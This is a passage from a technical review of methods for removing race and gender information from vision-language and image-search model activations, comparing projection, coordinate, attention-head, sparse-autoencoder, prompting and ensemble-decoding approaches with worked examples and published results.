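Suppose activations along one axis are −2 or +2 equally often for group A, and −0.5 or +0.5 equally often for group B. Both means are 0, so the difference of means has no component along this axis, and an edit based on that difference doesn't change the values on it. The group can still be identified from the absolute value, which is always 2 for group A and 0.5 for group B.

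A neural network can do this easily. For a value $x$, two simple units compute

$$\max(0,\, x - 1) + \max(0,\, -x - 1),$$

which is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. The group means of this new number differ, so a single layer can turn the leftover into an ordinary attribute direction again.

He and colleagues measured how much nonlinear information LEACE leaves in practice. They used four image encoders, including CLIP, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. After removing an attribute with LEACE, they trained new classifiers to detect it. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

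| Classifier | Tested on | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.863–0.903 |

LEACE prevented linear classifiers from recovering the attributes but left most of the information in place. The figures do not transfer directly to race in LLaVA, because these encoders do not generate text and many CelebA attributes are not protected. But a language model's layers are also nonlinear, so passing a linear test is weak evidence about what those layers could recover.

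Removing nonlinear information as well is much harder. Belrose and colleagues note in *LEACE* that erasers built for one family of nonlinear classifiers have generalised poorly to others. They conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the data-generating process is known in detail.

### Word embeddings that kept their clusters

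In the best-known example, word embeddings still carried gender associations after Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased them by deleting a gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original gender associations for 99.9% of words before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 98.3% accuracy before debiasing and 88.9% afterwards.

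Debiasing changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but hardly changed its relation to other words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program screening CVs could learn to prefer one such cluster without using any explicitly gendered word.

The choice of direction explains much of this result, which people often cite as evidence that linear removal is superficial. The clustering algorithm separates words with a flat boundary, so a 92.5% match almost certainly indicates that the two groups still had different means. The edit had removed a direction based on ten pairs such as "he" and "she", which did not capture the full difference between male- and female-associated words. LEACE or the mean-difference method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues would have removed that difference.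 A better choice of linear direction would not, however, remove the nonlinear information that He and colleagues found.

Removal that targets too little also leaves some bias in vision-language models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* that this bias is spread over a few subspaces, so methods that neutralise only the most affected coordinates miss some of it.

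### Gender within one occupation

Even a perfect linear removal can leave gender easy to detect among people with the same job. Suppose that 80% of women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are doctors, and that the proportions are reversed for men. One number in the activation is 1 for nurses and 0 for doctors. It encodes only occupation, but its mean is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. To make the means equal, an edit could lower the number by 0.3 for women and raise it by 0.3 for men:

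| | Nurse | Doctor | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The overall means are now equal, but among nurses, gender can be predicted perfectly from the number, which was not possible before the edit. The edit also makes a female nurse (0.7) harder to tell from a male doctor (0.3).

He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever an attribute and a task label are associated. An edit can then equalise the attribute's group means both overall and within each task category only if it also removes the linear information about the task.

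One practical case used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, the edited vectors still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because an attacker with only those vectors reached an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. The attacker's overall AUROC of 0.804 doesn't reveal this leak, because it is lower than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives.

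Another published method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, made the tube easier to detect. Within each diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on unedited vectors. He and colleagues also adapted LEACE to remove the differences within each diagnosis. This preserved linear information about the diagnosis much better, but left the tube about as detectable as before (0.767).

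This conflict is a reason to fit the edit for multimodal models on matched images. It does not arise with the photographs that Sun and colleagues used, because every person appears as both a man and a woman, so gender and occupation are not associated. It could arise if the edit were fitted on ordinary photographs in which most nurses are women.

### How the attribute gets back in

Some information survives because GGSS estimates its directions from the average of an image's visual tokens, which misses signals that cancel out. Suppose a forehead token has the value +1 for one group and −1 for another, and a chin token has the reverse. The average is 0 for both groups, but either token alone identifies the group. Attention in the language model can process the tokens separately and copy the signal into the text tokens.

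Other features of the picture can also stand in for the attribute. GGSS, for example, does not directly learn about hairstyle or clothes. An operator could widen the edit to include them, but the model would then lose the ability to describe them. Occupation can also stand in for gender, because a model that has learned that most nurses are women can guess a nurse's gender without information from the nurse's face. Matched test images hide this problem because they hold clothes and setting constant. A model could give equal salary estimates for the male and female versions of a photograph but give women lower estimates in ordinary pictures because of their clothes.

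The PARzero samples that Ratzlaff and colleagues published show that the substitute wording can stay very close in meaning to the original. The race edit changed "a black man" to "a man with dark skin", which someone counting race words could score as a success. The gender edit changed "a young man with blond hair" to "a tan-skinned person", which removed gender from the phrase but added skin tone. The phrase "a native of India" came from an edit aimed at age, so it is not a failure to remove race.

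A direction can also fail on people who were not in the data used to estimate it. For LEACE, He and colleagues show that the squared error grows with the ratio of the activation vector's length to the number of training images. They fitted vectors of 768 numbers with about 93,000 images, and some linear information still remained detectable in new people's images. The version of LEACE for visual tokens had only about 400 images for much longer vectors. Matched photographs reduce the noise in GGSS's estimate, but Sun and colleagues warn that its performance is not guaranteed on images unlike the ones they tested.

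Removing race and gender separately can leave their combinations intact. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for Black women and white men, and −1 for Black men and white women. With equal numbers in each group, the mean is 0 for women, men, Black people and white people. An edit based on the means for race and for gender would leave this number unchanged, even if the model used it to treat Black women differently from everyone else. Treating every combination as its own group solves this. Five races and two genders make ten groups, which need up to nine directions. The photographs used for GGSS include all ten versions of each person, so this would be possible, but Sun and colleagues leave combined groups to future work.

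### Does bias inside the model predict bias in its answers?

Xiao and colleagues doubt projection methods because the information in a model's activations poorly predicts how biased its answers will be. For example, the two LLaVA-1.6 models could recognise race but showed no racial gap when comparing incomes.

Two experiments suggest that the effect of an edit depends on whether the layers after it can adapt. In the first, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the vectors that BERT, a text model, computes for short biographies. They measured how much more often a classifier recognised professions for one gender than the other. Across professions, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose slightly but the gap grew to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

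In the second case, the chest X-ray study, the output of a linear classifier trained to detect a collapsed lung also predicted who had a chest tube, with an AUROC of 0.909. After LEACE, this AUROC fell to 0.569 for a newly trained linear classifier, but was still 0.880 for a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors.

The later layers of a multimodal model stay fixed when someone installs an edit, so they cannot adapt as these classifiers did. This is one reason an incomplete removal can work well. The benefit may therefore disappear if someone fine-tunes the model with the edit in place.

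### When reducing one bias increases another

An edit can also change biases it did not target. Chand and colleagues tested this in text models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to a stereotyped sentence and to one that contradicted the stereotype. When they targeted race, a score combining fairness and coherence fell on average by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for professions.

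But those debiasing methods were often ineffective even on their targets. Subtracting a bias direction at one layer reduced stereotyped choices on the target in 35% of runs, and subtracting it at five layers did so in 42.5%. An edit with random effects would reduce them in about half of runs. The study is therefore better evidence about poorly aimed edits than about the side effects of a successful one.

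Evidence from older kinds of machine learning supports this. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. Random side effects would also reduce fairness about half the time, so the average is less alarming than the maximum. The review also cites work that found the damage depended most on how strongly the attributes were correlated.

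A method that reduces bias for one attribute can also increase it for another. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that intervening on features chosen by their influence on the output reduced gender and race bias by 6 to 34%. The same approach increased education bias by 75.5%, whereas choosing features by correlation reduced it by 30.7%.

### Why complete erasure may be unnecessary

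Defenders of these edits can reply that operators care about the model's answers, which can improve even if the information remains. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* supports this, because it reduced gender and race bias without reducing the model's accuracy at recognising names. So does GGSS, which achieved more than half of its reduction in Qwen3-VL's racial gap on salary questions at a strength where the model could still usually name race. Xiao and colleagues' own method combines the model's predictions for versions of the image representation steered towards each group, without erasing anything. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's gender bias on GenderBias-VL from 23.2% to 7.9%.

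This reply is convincing for a fixed model that does a known job on familiar kinds of images. Complete erasure would also prevent legitimate uses, such as describing a patient. But better answers are evidence only about the questions tested. The leftover information can begin to affect answers when the prompts or images change, and no published edit justifies a promise that race cannot influence an answer.

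### Testing for leftovers

He and colleagues recommend testing with nonlinear classifiers and reporting results within each task category. For a multimodal model, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Separate the people.** Use one set of people to fit the edit, a second to train the probes and a third to test them. If photographs of one person appear in two sets, a probe can succeed by recognising the person.
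2. **Record activations in several places.** Give the edited model ordinary requests, such as "Describe this image", and save the activations just after the edit, halfway through the language model and at the last prompt token in the final layer. A rise between two places suggests that later layers are rebuilding the attribute.
3. **Train two kinds of probe.** Fit a linear probe and a small neural network at each place, on averaged tokens and on individual face tokens. Do the same for the unedited model, and once more with shuffled labels to see what chance looks like.
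4. **Calculate the share left.** Divide the edited model's advantage over guessing by the unedited model's: $(\text{AUROC}_{\text{edited}} - 0.5)\,/\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{unedited}} - 0.5)$. A fall from 0.95 to 0.86 leaves 80%.
5. **Look within groups.** Repeat the calculation for each occupation and each combination of race and gender.
6. **Compare matched and ordinary photographs.** Train the probes on ordinary photographs and test them on both kinds. A much higher score on the ordinary ones suggests that clothes, hair or setting give the attribute away.
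7. **Measure the answers.** Count indirect wording such as "dark skin" as well as race words, and check outcome gaps for every protected attribute, including those the edit did not target.

With 100 test images per group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08, so a score of 0.56 would not show that anything is left. Probe results become useful when an operator reads them together with the answers:

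| Probes on matched images | Answers | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe succeeds | Gap remains | The edit missed some directions | Estimate it again with more people or more directions |
| Only the neural network succeeds | Gap remains | Later layers may be using nonlinear information | Try a method that acts on the answers |
| Either succeeds | No gap | These questions do not draw on the information | Use the edit for these questions, and test again after any change |
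| Both fail | Gap on matched images | The probes are too weak, since the answers themselves reveal the attribute | Train them on more data |
| Both fail | Gap only on ordinary photographs | Clothes, hair, setting or picture quality | Decide which of these the task needs |

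## Removing attributes from image search and classification models

Removing an attribute is easier in image search than in a model that writes text, because image search only compares the edited vector with other vectors. Researchers deleted gender directions from search models more than a year before Ratzlaff and colleagues tried it on LLaVA, and have since developed several more precise edits.

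### How search results become skewed

CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. Training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together. To compare two vectors, the software scales both to length 1, multiplies their corresponding entries and adds the products, which gives their cosine similarity.

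To search a collection, the software ranks the images by their similarity to the query. To classify an image without further training (*zero-shot*), it compares the image with one text per class, such as "a photo of a nurse", and picks the class whose text is most similar.

CLIP learned from web captions, and its vector for "doctor" is unusually close to "male". A search for doctors therefore favours images of men. The usual measure of this is

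$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_a \ln \frac{\hat p_a}{p_a},$$

averaged over queries. Here $\hat p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the top $k$ results, and $p_a$ is the share it should have. Some papers set $p_a$ to an equal share for every group, others to the group's share of the collection. If half the collection shows women and 60 of the top 100 results show men, the skew is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. If all 100 show men, it is 0.69.

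Even an unbiased system would usually score above 0, because drawing 100 images at random from a balanced collection of 1,000 gives an average skew of about 0.07. A system could lower its skew by returning irrelevant pictures, so most papers also report *recall*, which is how often the image that belongs to a caption appears near the top of the results.

### A ranking before and after projection

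Suppose each vector has three numbers. The first represents gender, with positive values for men. The second measures how strongly the vector relates to doctors, and the third represents everything else. The query "a photo of a doctor" has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), so it leans male.

| Image | Vector | Original score | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.87 | 0.64 |
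| Man in a waiting room | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Female doctor | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Woman in a waiting room | (−0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | −0.19 | 0.36 |

At first the top two results are both men, and one of them is not a doctor. Projecting gender out of the query leaves (0, 0.8, 0), or (0, 1, 0) after rescaling. The two doctors now take the top two places, and the skew of the top two falls from 0.69 to 0. The image vectors still contain gender, but it no longer affects the ranking because it is multiplied by the query's gender component, which is now zero.

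### Directions from prompts

The simplest method finds the gender direction from text, without images or labels. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) embedded phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and projected those embeddings out of the query. This did not work well by itself. On a hair-colour test with celebrity photographs, using the large CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.1%.

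An added calibration step takes pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and shrinks the directions along which the two differ. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 76.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. In searches of face photographs for phrases like "a photo of a smart person", calibration cut gender skew from 0.206 to 0.102 on the smaller encoder, ViT-B/32. On ViT-L/14, gender skew fell only from 0.206 to 0.200, but racial skew fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

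One direction may not suit every query. Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, point out that the difference between a male and a female nurse need not match the difference between a baby boy and a baby girl. Their method corrects each query separately:

1. A language model with 7 billion parameters rewrites the query for each group, for example as "a picture of a male nurse". The software projects out the differences between these versions and the original, together with some generic gender prompts.
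2. From a set of reference photographs with gender or race labels, the software picks the 100 images of each group that are closest to the query. It then moves the query as little as possible until its average similarity to each group is the same.

The second step is there because text and images can encode gender along different directions. A query with no gender component according to the prompts may still be closer to pictures of men. For two groups with mean image vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the published solution simplifies to

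$$z^* \propto z - (z \cdot d)\,d, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert},$$

where $z$ is the query after step 1. This is ordinary ablation of a difference of means, except that the means come from images near the query.

Gerych and colleagues searched FairFace, a set of labelled face photographs, for negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". The table gives the skew of the top 500 results.

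| Method | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.808 | 0.772 |
| Prompt projection | 0.520 | 0.155 | 0.808 | 0.744 |
| BendVLM | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.553 | 0.462 |

Prompt projection made gender skew much worse on one encoder and halved it on the other, so it needs to be tested on each encoder before use. BendVLM improved the results in every column. On the hair-colour task with ViT-B/16, it also raised the AUROC for the worst-served group from 0.701 to 0.772, about the same as prompt projection.

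BendVLM had an advantage because its reference photographs came from the same dataset as the test images. With FairFace as the reference for celebrity photographs, gender skew on ViT-B/16 still fell from 0.377 to 0.220, compared with 0.191 when the reference photographs came from the same dataset. The labeled photographs therefore don't have to come from the collection that people search.

As a side effect, removing gender raised racial skew from 0.61 to 0.84 in searches for hair colours. (The paper's table labels these figures as KL divergence, but KL divergence can never exceed the skew, so the two columns are almost certainly swapped.) Using only the second step left racial skew roughly unchanged, which suggests that the prompt-based projection caused the rise.

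### Single coordinates or a subspace

Another approach edits individual coordinates of the embedding. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) introduced selective feature imputation for debiasing (SFID). SFID trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict gender from the embeddings of labelled faces, then selects the 50 coordinates that contribute most to its predictions, out of 512 for ViT-B/32. At inference, SFID replaces each of these coordinates with its average over images for which the forest predicted gender with low confidence.

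In a test on XVLM, another model with paired encoders, replacing the coordinates with these averages lowered skew from 0.446 to 0.041, while replacing them with zeros lowered it only to 0.223.

Zhao and colleagues raise three objections, based on tests that replaced 100 coordinates instead of 50:

- **Attributes share coordinates.** Of the top 100 coordinates for each attribute, gender and race share 37, gender and age 31, and age and race 20. Overwriting the gender coordinates therefore changes some that matter for race.
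- **The coordinates change between datasets.** The top 50 gender coordinates for FairFace and for FACET have only 24 in common.
- **Most of the information survives.** After the replacement, a linear probe still identified gender 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% before. For race the figures were 70.9% and 71.4%.

The third objection is by far the strongest. Two random sets of 100 coordinates out of 512 would share 19.5 on average, so the overlap between age and race is what chance would produce, although the overlap between gender and race is nearly twice that. The drift between datasets is hard to interpret without a control, and Zhao and colleagues report none. Two forests trained on different halves of FairFace might also disagree, because a forest's selection among coordinates that carry the same information can be almost arbitrary.

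Their alternative, subspace projection debiasing (SPD), finds directions with INLP, deletes them, and resets that part of the vector to the average of the hard-to-predict images. Like SFID, it needs labelled examples. Deleting five directions lowered the probe's accuracy on gender from 94.7% to 67.7% and on race from 71.4% to 27.5%, and hardly affected the other attributes. Deleting ten removed too much, because removing race then also cut accuracy on gender to 68.3%.

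The table compares the two methods. The gender gap is the average difference between men and women in FACET's occupation classes, and the last two columns come from searches of 1,000 Flickr30K photographs.

| Encoder | Edit | Accuracy | Gender gap (points) | Right image ranked first | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 52.2% | 11.60 | 58.9% | 0.172 |
| | SFID | 52.1% | 10.15 | 58.5% | 0.074 |
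| | SPD | 51.3% | 9.94 | 59.7% | 0.070 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 51.9% | 11.08 | 57.2% | 0.188 |
| | SFID | 50.9% | 9.63 | 56.9% | 0.141 |
| | SPD | 51.4% | 9.55 | 57.0% | 0.118 |
| XVLM | None | 55.7% | 11.72 | 80.8% | 0.236 |
| | SFID | 53.7% | 9.91 | 78.0% | 0.203 |
| | SPD | 54.3% | 9.85 | 79.1% | 0.186 |

SPD has the lower bias score every time, but the differences in the gender gap are at most 0.21 points, with standard deviations of about 0.8. On ViT-B/32, both skew scores are about as low as random drawing would give, so that test can't show which method is better.

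SPD removed far more gender information than SFID according to the probe results, but its bias scores were hardly any better. Zhao and colleagues are probably right that gender occupies a subspace, but deleting more of that subspace seems to do little to reduce bias on these tasks. Most of the gender information that a probe can find may not affect which occupation CLIP chooses.

### Attention heads

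Some methods edit the encoder's internal parts instead of the final image embedding. Each attention layer in CLIP has several *heads* that work in parallel, each drawing different information from the image patches. A summary token, CLS, collects information from all the patches, and the encoder produces the image embedding from this token.

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) uses labelled inputs to find the heads that encode demographic information. It then replaces those heads' activations at the CLS token with a demographic prototype or zeros. The abstract reports significantly less gender and ethnicity bias in search and zero-shot classification without a loss of performance, but gives no figures.

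*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a related experiment that replaced the outputs of four attention heads in the last three layers of ViT-L/14 with their averages over all images. Gender bias fell modestly, from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy rose by 0.42%. The paper presents this as a way to check that the heads carry demographic information, not as a remedy.

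Unlike SFID, head edits may not depend much on the replacement value, since *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found no difference between using averages and zeros. The harder problem is that a head can be both useful and biased. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard) found that CLIP's most informative heads improve its performance while amplifying bias, so switching one off would reduce both bias and performance.

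### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate information that is mixed together within a head or a coordinate. It turns a vector $v$ into units $z$, then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e v + b_e), \qquad \hat v = W_d z + b_d.$$

*TopK* sets all but the $K$ largest values to zero. Each unit has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, so $\hat v$ is a weighted sum of $K$ directions plus a constant. If one unit responds to old faces and another to beards, an operator can set the first to zero and keep the second.

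The autoencoder itself must be trained, by adjusting $W_e$, $W_d$ and the constants until $\hat v$ is close to $v$ over many examples. An and colleagues used $K = 20$ and 110,000 training steps, which took 1.4 hours of GPU time for an autoencoder with 17 million parameters. Training requires face images but not demographic labels, which are used afterwards to identify which units respond to which group.

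Switching off the gender units lowered gender skew in image search by 8.0%, but switching off only the age units lowered it by 8.1%, and only the race units by 7.9%. Part of the reduction may come from something all three edits share, such as the autoencoder's errors in rebuilding the embedding. A classifier could still identify gender from the rebuilt vectors 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the originals.

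*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the errors introduced by rebuilding the embedding. It takes the encoder weights of the selected units as directions and projects them out of the original embedding. The paper reports substantially better fairness on celebrity and FairFace photographs with no loss of task performance. *SEM* (2026) edits only the text embedding. It turns down the units tied to bias and preserves those relevant to the query, so a search for "nurse" should keep its medical content. It also requires training a separate autoencoder of 16,384 units for each version of CLIP.

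### Choosing how much to leave

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also derives directions from prompts, but makes two changes. First, it deletes only the *difference* between the embeddings of group prompts. The embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" span a plane that also contains their average, which mostly represents "doctor". Deleting the whole plane would therefore remove "doctor" along with gender. A language model writes the prompts for each query, with several paraphrases per group, so the method needs no images or labels.

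The second change is to stop short of full removal. Let $a$ be the length of the embedding's part inside the attribute subspace and $b$ the length of the rest, so that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The edit shrinks the first part from $a$ to $x$ and lengthens the second so that the vector keeps its length of 1. The loss of meaning is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new and old vectors:

$$V(x) = 1 - ax - b\sqrt{1 - x^2}.$$

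Full removal, at $x = 0$, gives the largest loss, $1 - b$. The method chooses the $x$ at which the remaining attribute and the loss of meaning are equal fractions of their maximum values, $x/a = V(x)/(1-b)$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{E - b\sqrt{E^2 - a^2}}{E^2 + b^2}, \qquad E = a + \frac{1-b}{a}.$$

For the query in the ranking example, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, so $x = 0.24$. The edited query keeps 40% of the original's gender component, and its similarity to the original is 0.92, compared with 0.80 after full projection. The male doctor now scores 0.77, the female doctor 0.63, the man in the waiting room 0.54, and the woman in the waiting room 0.16. Partial removal is therefore enough to rank both doctors first.

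The formula almost always leaves about the same fraction of the component. The fraction is 38% when $a$ is small and reaches 50% only as $a$ approaches 1. An operator could probably get similar results by subtracting a fixed 60% of the component and rescaling.

Partial removal also explains why it helps to edit the image vectors as well as the query. Gender affects the score through the product of the query's gender component and the image's. If an edit leaves 40% of a component, editing either the query or the image leaves 40% of the effect, and editing both leaves 16%. In searches of Flickr30K with ViT-L/14, editing both lowered skew from 0.203 to 0.118, while editing only the text or only the images lowered it to about 0.133.

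The guarantee in the paper's title is weak in practice. It limits how much the similarity between an image and a text can change, to at most $\sqrt{2V}$ for the image plus $\sqrt{2V}$ for the text. If both vectors had the $a$ and $b$ of the example query, a similarity could change by up to 0.8, which is enough to reverse almost any ranking. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover recall or classification accuracy. The measured losses are much smaller than it allows:

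| Edit to ViT-L/14 | Flickr30K skew | Right image in top 5 | FACET gender gap (points) | FACET F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 91.0% | 8.9 | 70.8 |
| Prompt projection | 0.141 | 84.4% | 9.0 | 68.6 |
| Prompt projection, calibrated | 0.143 | 85.3% | 9.2 | 69.3 |
| SFID | 0.136 | 86.8% | 9.3 | 69.2 |
| Closed-form method | 0.118 | 90.4% | 8.3 | 70.7 |

The closed-form method reduced search skew by 42% and lowered recall by less than a point. On COCO photographs, it also reduced skew across combinations of gender and skin tone from 0.134 to 0.101, but recall fell from 83.8% to 81.1%.

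Classification improved much less. The closed-form method narrowed the FACET gap by 0.6 points, and the other three edits in the table slightly widened it. In search, a query's male bias directly affects which images rank first, so correcting the query changes the results. Gaps in classification can also come from the photographs, for instance if women in some occupation appear with fewer tools, and removing gender information would not fix that.

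### Why these edits need not carry over to models that write text

Many of these edits would not affect LLaVA. It uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so correcting a query vector would have no effect. It also takes the vectors of the individual patches, not the single final embedding that SFID and SPD edit. Changing attention heads only at the CLS token leaves the patch vectors at that layer unchanged. Gerych and colleagues tested captions on an older model, ClipCap, because it is one of the few that work from the final embedding.

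Results are weak even when an edit reaches the text generator. SFID barely changed a combined measure of gender errors in ClipCap's captions (3.24 before, 3.12 after), but it lowered caption quality from 34.6 to 32.1 on METEOR, which measures overlap with human captions. Gerych and colleagues compared captions for 20 images whose original captions were harmful. BendVLM made 6 less harmful and 3 more harmful, and left 11 about the same. They also found less negative sentiment and smaller differences between races across 1,600 images. But they had chosen these images because the original captions contained words such as "murder" or "prison". Almost any change to the model would make such captions milder on average, so the test needed a comparison with a random edit of the same size.

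A component removed from a search query cannot affect the ranking, because the score is a sum of products, but later layers of a language model can still use whatever the edit leaves behind. The edit can also damage a language model in different ways, as when Pixtral produced unreadable answers with an adapted BendVLM.

Later layers can also create a bias that the original encoder did not show. In the text-guided encoder that Azizi and colleagues studied, crime words drew the highlight towards Black people more often than occupation words did. Giving the prompt to only the last two of the six added layers reproduced 93% of this effect. Without text, the original encoder's highlights did not favour the Black woman in a group of four women.

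The sparse autoencoder of An and colleagues is an exception, because they attach it to the encoder's patch vectors, which the language model takes as input. It reduces bias in the text that LLaVA-1.5 generates. On InternVL2-8B, however, switching off the gender units at full strength lowered the reasoning score on the MME benchmark from 537 to 401.

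## Choosing between removal and other methods that leave the weights alone

An operator can also reduce bias without deleting anything from the activations, by changing the prompt, combining the model's predictions for several versions of a person, or adjusting the scores of individual words just before the model picks one. A fourth method edits the activations, but learns the edit from the model's answers instead of estimating where the attribute is represented. No published study tests all of these methods on the same models and questions, so any comparison has to draw on separate tests.

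### Asking the model to be fair

Prompting requires the fewest resources and is the only option available to people who use a closed model through a company's interface. Sun and colleagues added one instruction to every question in their bias tests, telling the model not to let perceived race, ethnicity or gender influence the answer and to use only relevant visual evidence.

| Model | Salary and education (thousandths) | Income comparison | Nurse/doctor gap (points) | Average change | GGSS |
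|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 25.8 → 18.9 | 0.243 → 0.281 | 42.5 → 42.5 | −4% | −55% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 8.7 → 16.1 | 0 → 0 | 60 → 35 | +21% | −90% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 9.0 | 0 → 0 | 62.5 → 57.5 | −37% | −80% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.7 → 14.3 | 0.368 → 0.299 | 40 → 45 | −3% | −60% |

The same prompt instruction cut the racial gap on salary questions by 66% in one LLaVA model and raised it by 85% in another that differs mainly in its language model. The comparison with GGSS is a little unfair to prompting, because GGSS used the best of five strengths while the instruction had only one wording. But an operator can't predict which wording will help which model.

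Monteiro Paes and colleagues found similar results when they asked models to choose between a man and a woman. A debiasing prompt changed Per-Occupation Bias by at most 1.3 points in four of five multimodal models. In the fifth, Llama-3.2-11B, it raised bias from 30.2% to 39.2% and lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 87.2%. Prompting lowered bias by 6 to 10 points in three text-only models, so results from text-only models don't reliably predict how prompting affects multimodal ones.

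Longer prompts can have more effect, but they can also make the model less accurate. The *explanation* prompt tells the model to identify possible biases in the answer options before it answers. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's gender bias on GenderBias-VL by 41%, but also lowered its score on MMBench, a general benchmark, by 14 points. On one question about a legal secretary, the model's probability for the correct answer fell from 94% to 16%. The bias score improved because the model had become less likely to give that answer for either gender. An operator could avoid much of the loss on general questions by adding the prompt only to requests about people, but the model would still do badly on the legal secretary question.

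*Reprompting*, which asks the model to remove any bias from its first reply, had little effect on outcome gaps. On GenderBias-VL, it raised bias slightly in LLaVA-1.5 and by 2.7 points in InternVL2, but lowered it by 1.9 points in Qwen3-VL.

Prompting seems to reduce mentions of protected attributes more than PAR does, at least in Llama-3.2. In the study by Ratzlaff and colleagues, where GPT-4o counted the mentions, reprompting cut Llama's age mentions on SocialCounterfactuals from 869 to 326 per 1,000 replies, compared with 893 under PAR. Gender mentions fell to 961 with reprompting, compared with 1,564 under PAR.

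These figures need care because the published GPT-4o counts for the two prompts are identical on SocialCounterfactuals and FACET for age, gender and race. Two different image sets would not produce six matching numbers, so one set of counts is probably a copying error. The sentiment results for prompting are also inconsistent, because a range of 48 negative replies per 1,000 across six races requires a variance of at least 192, but the paper gives 53 for Llama with reprompting. The variance is too small for the range in all four prompting rows of that table, but not in the rows for PAR, PARzero and the unmodified models.

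The DA-COCO counts, which have no such duplication, are mixed. GPT-4o counted 3,396 gender mentions per 1,000 replies from unmodified Llama, 1,180 after reprompting and 488 after the explanation prompt. The word-pair count rose instead, from 607 to 856 and 1,663. Replies that discuss the model's possible biases may contain many gender words that do not describe the person in the picture, which would explain the difference. For race on the same images, PAR did better than either prompt by GPT-4o's count (69 mentions, compared with 125 and 155).

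### Combining predictions for several groups

Xiao and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (CED), keeps the attribute and adds the missing alternatives. For gender, it works as follows:

1. **Find the directions.** Logistic regression learns to tell men from women at each layer of the vision encoder and projector, using 1,000 labelled photographs per gender.
2. **Build the other version.** The software classifies the person in the user's image and pushes the visual activations away from that gender. It never generates a new picture.
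3. **Find the disagreement.** For each new word, the language model processes both versions. The software converts the activations at several middle and late layers into word probabilities, and selects the layer where the two versions differ most.
4. **Combine.** It takes a weighted average of the two sets of word scores at that layer and picks the next word from the result. Words with less than a tenth of the top word's probability for the original image are not eligible.

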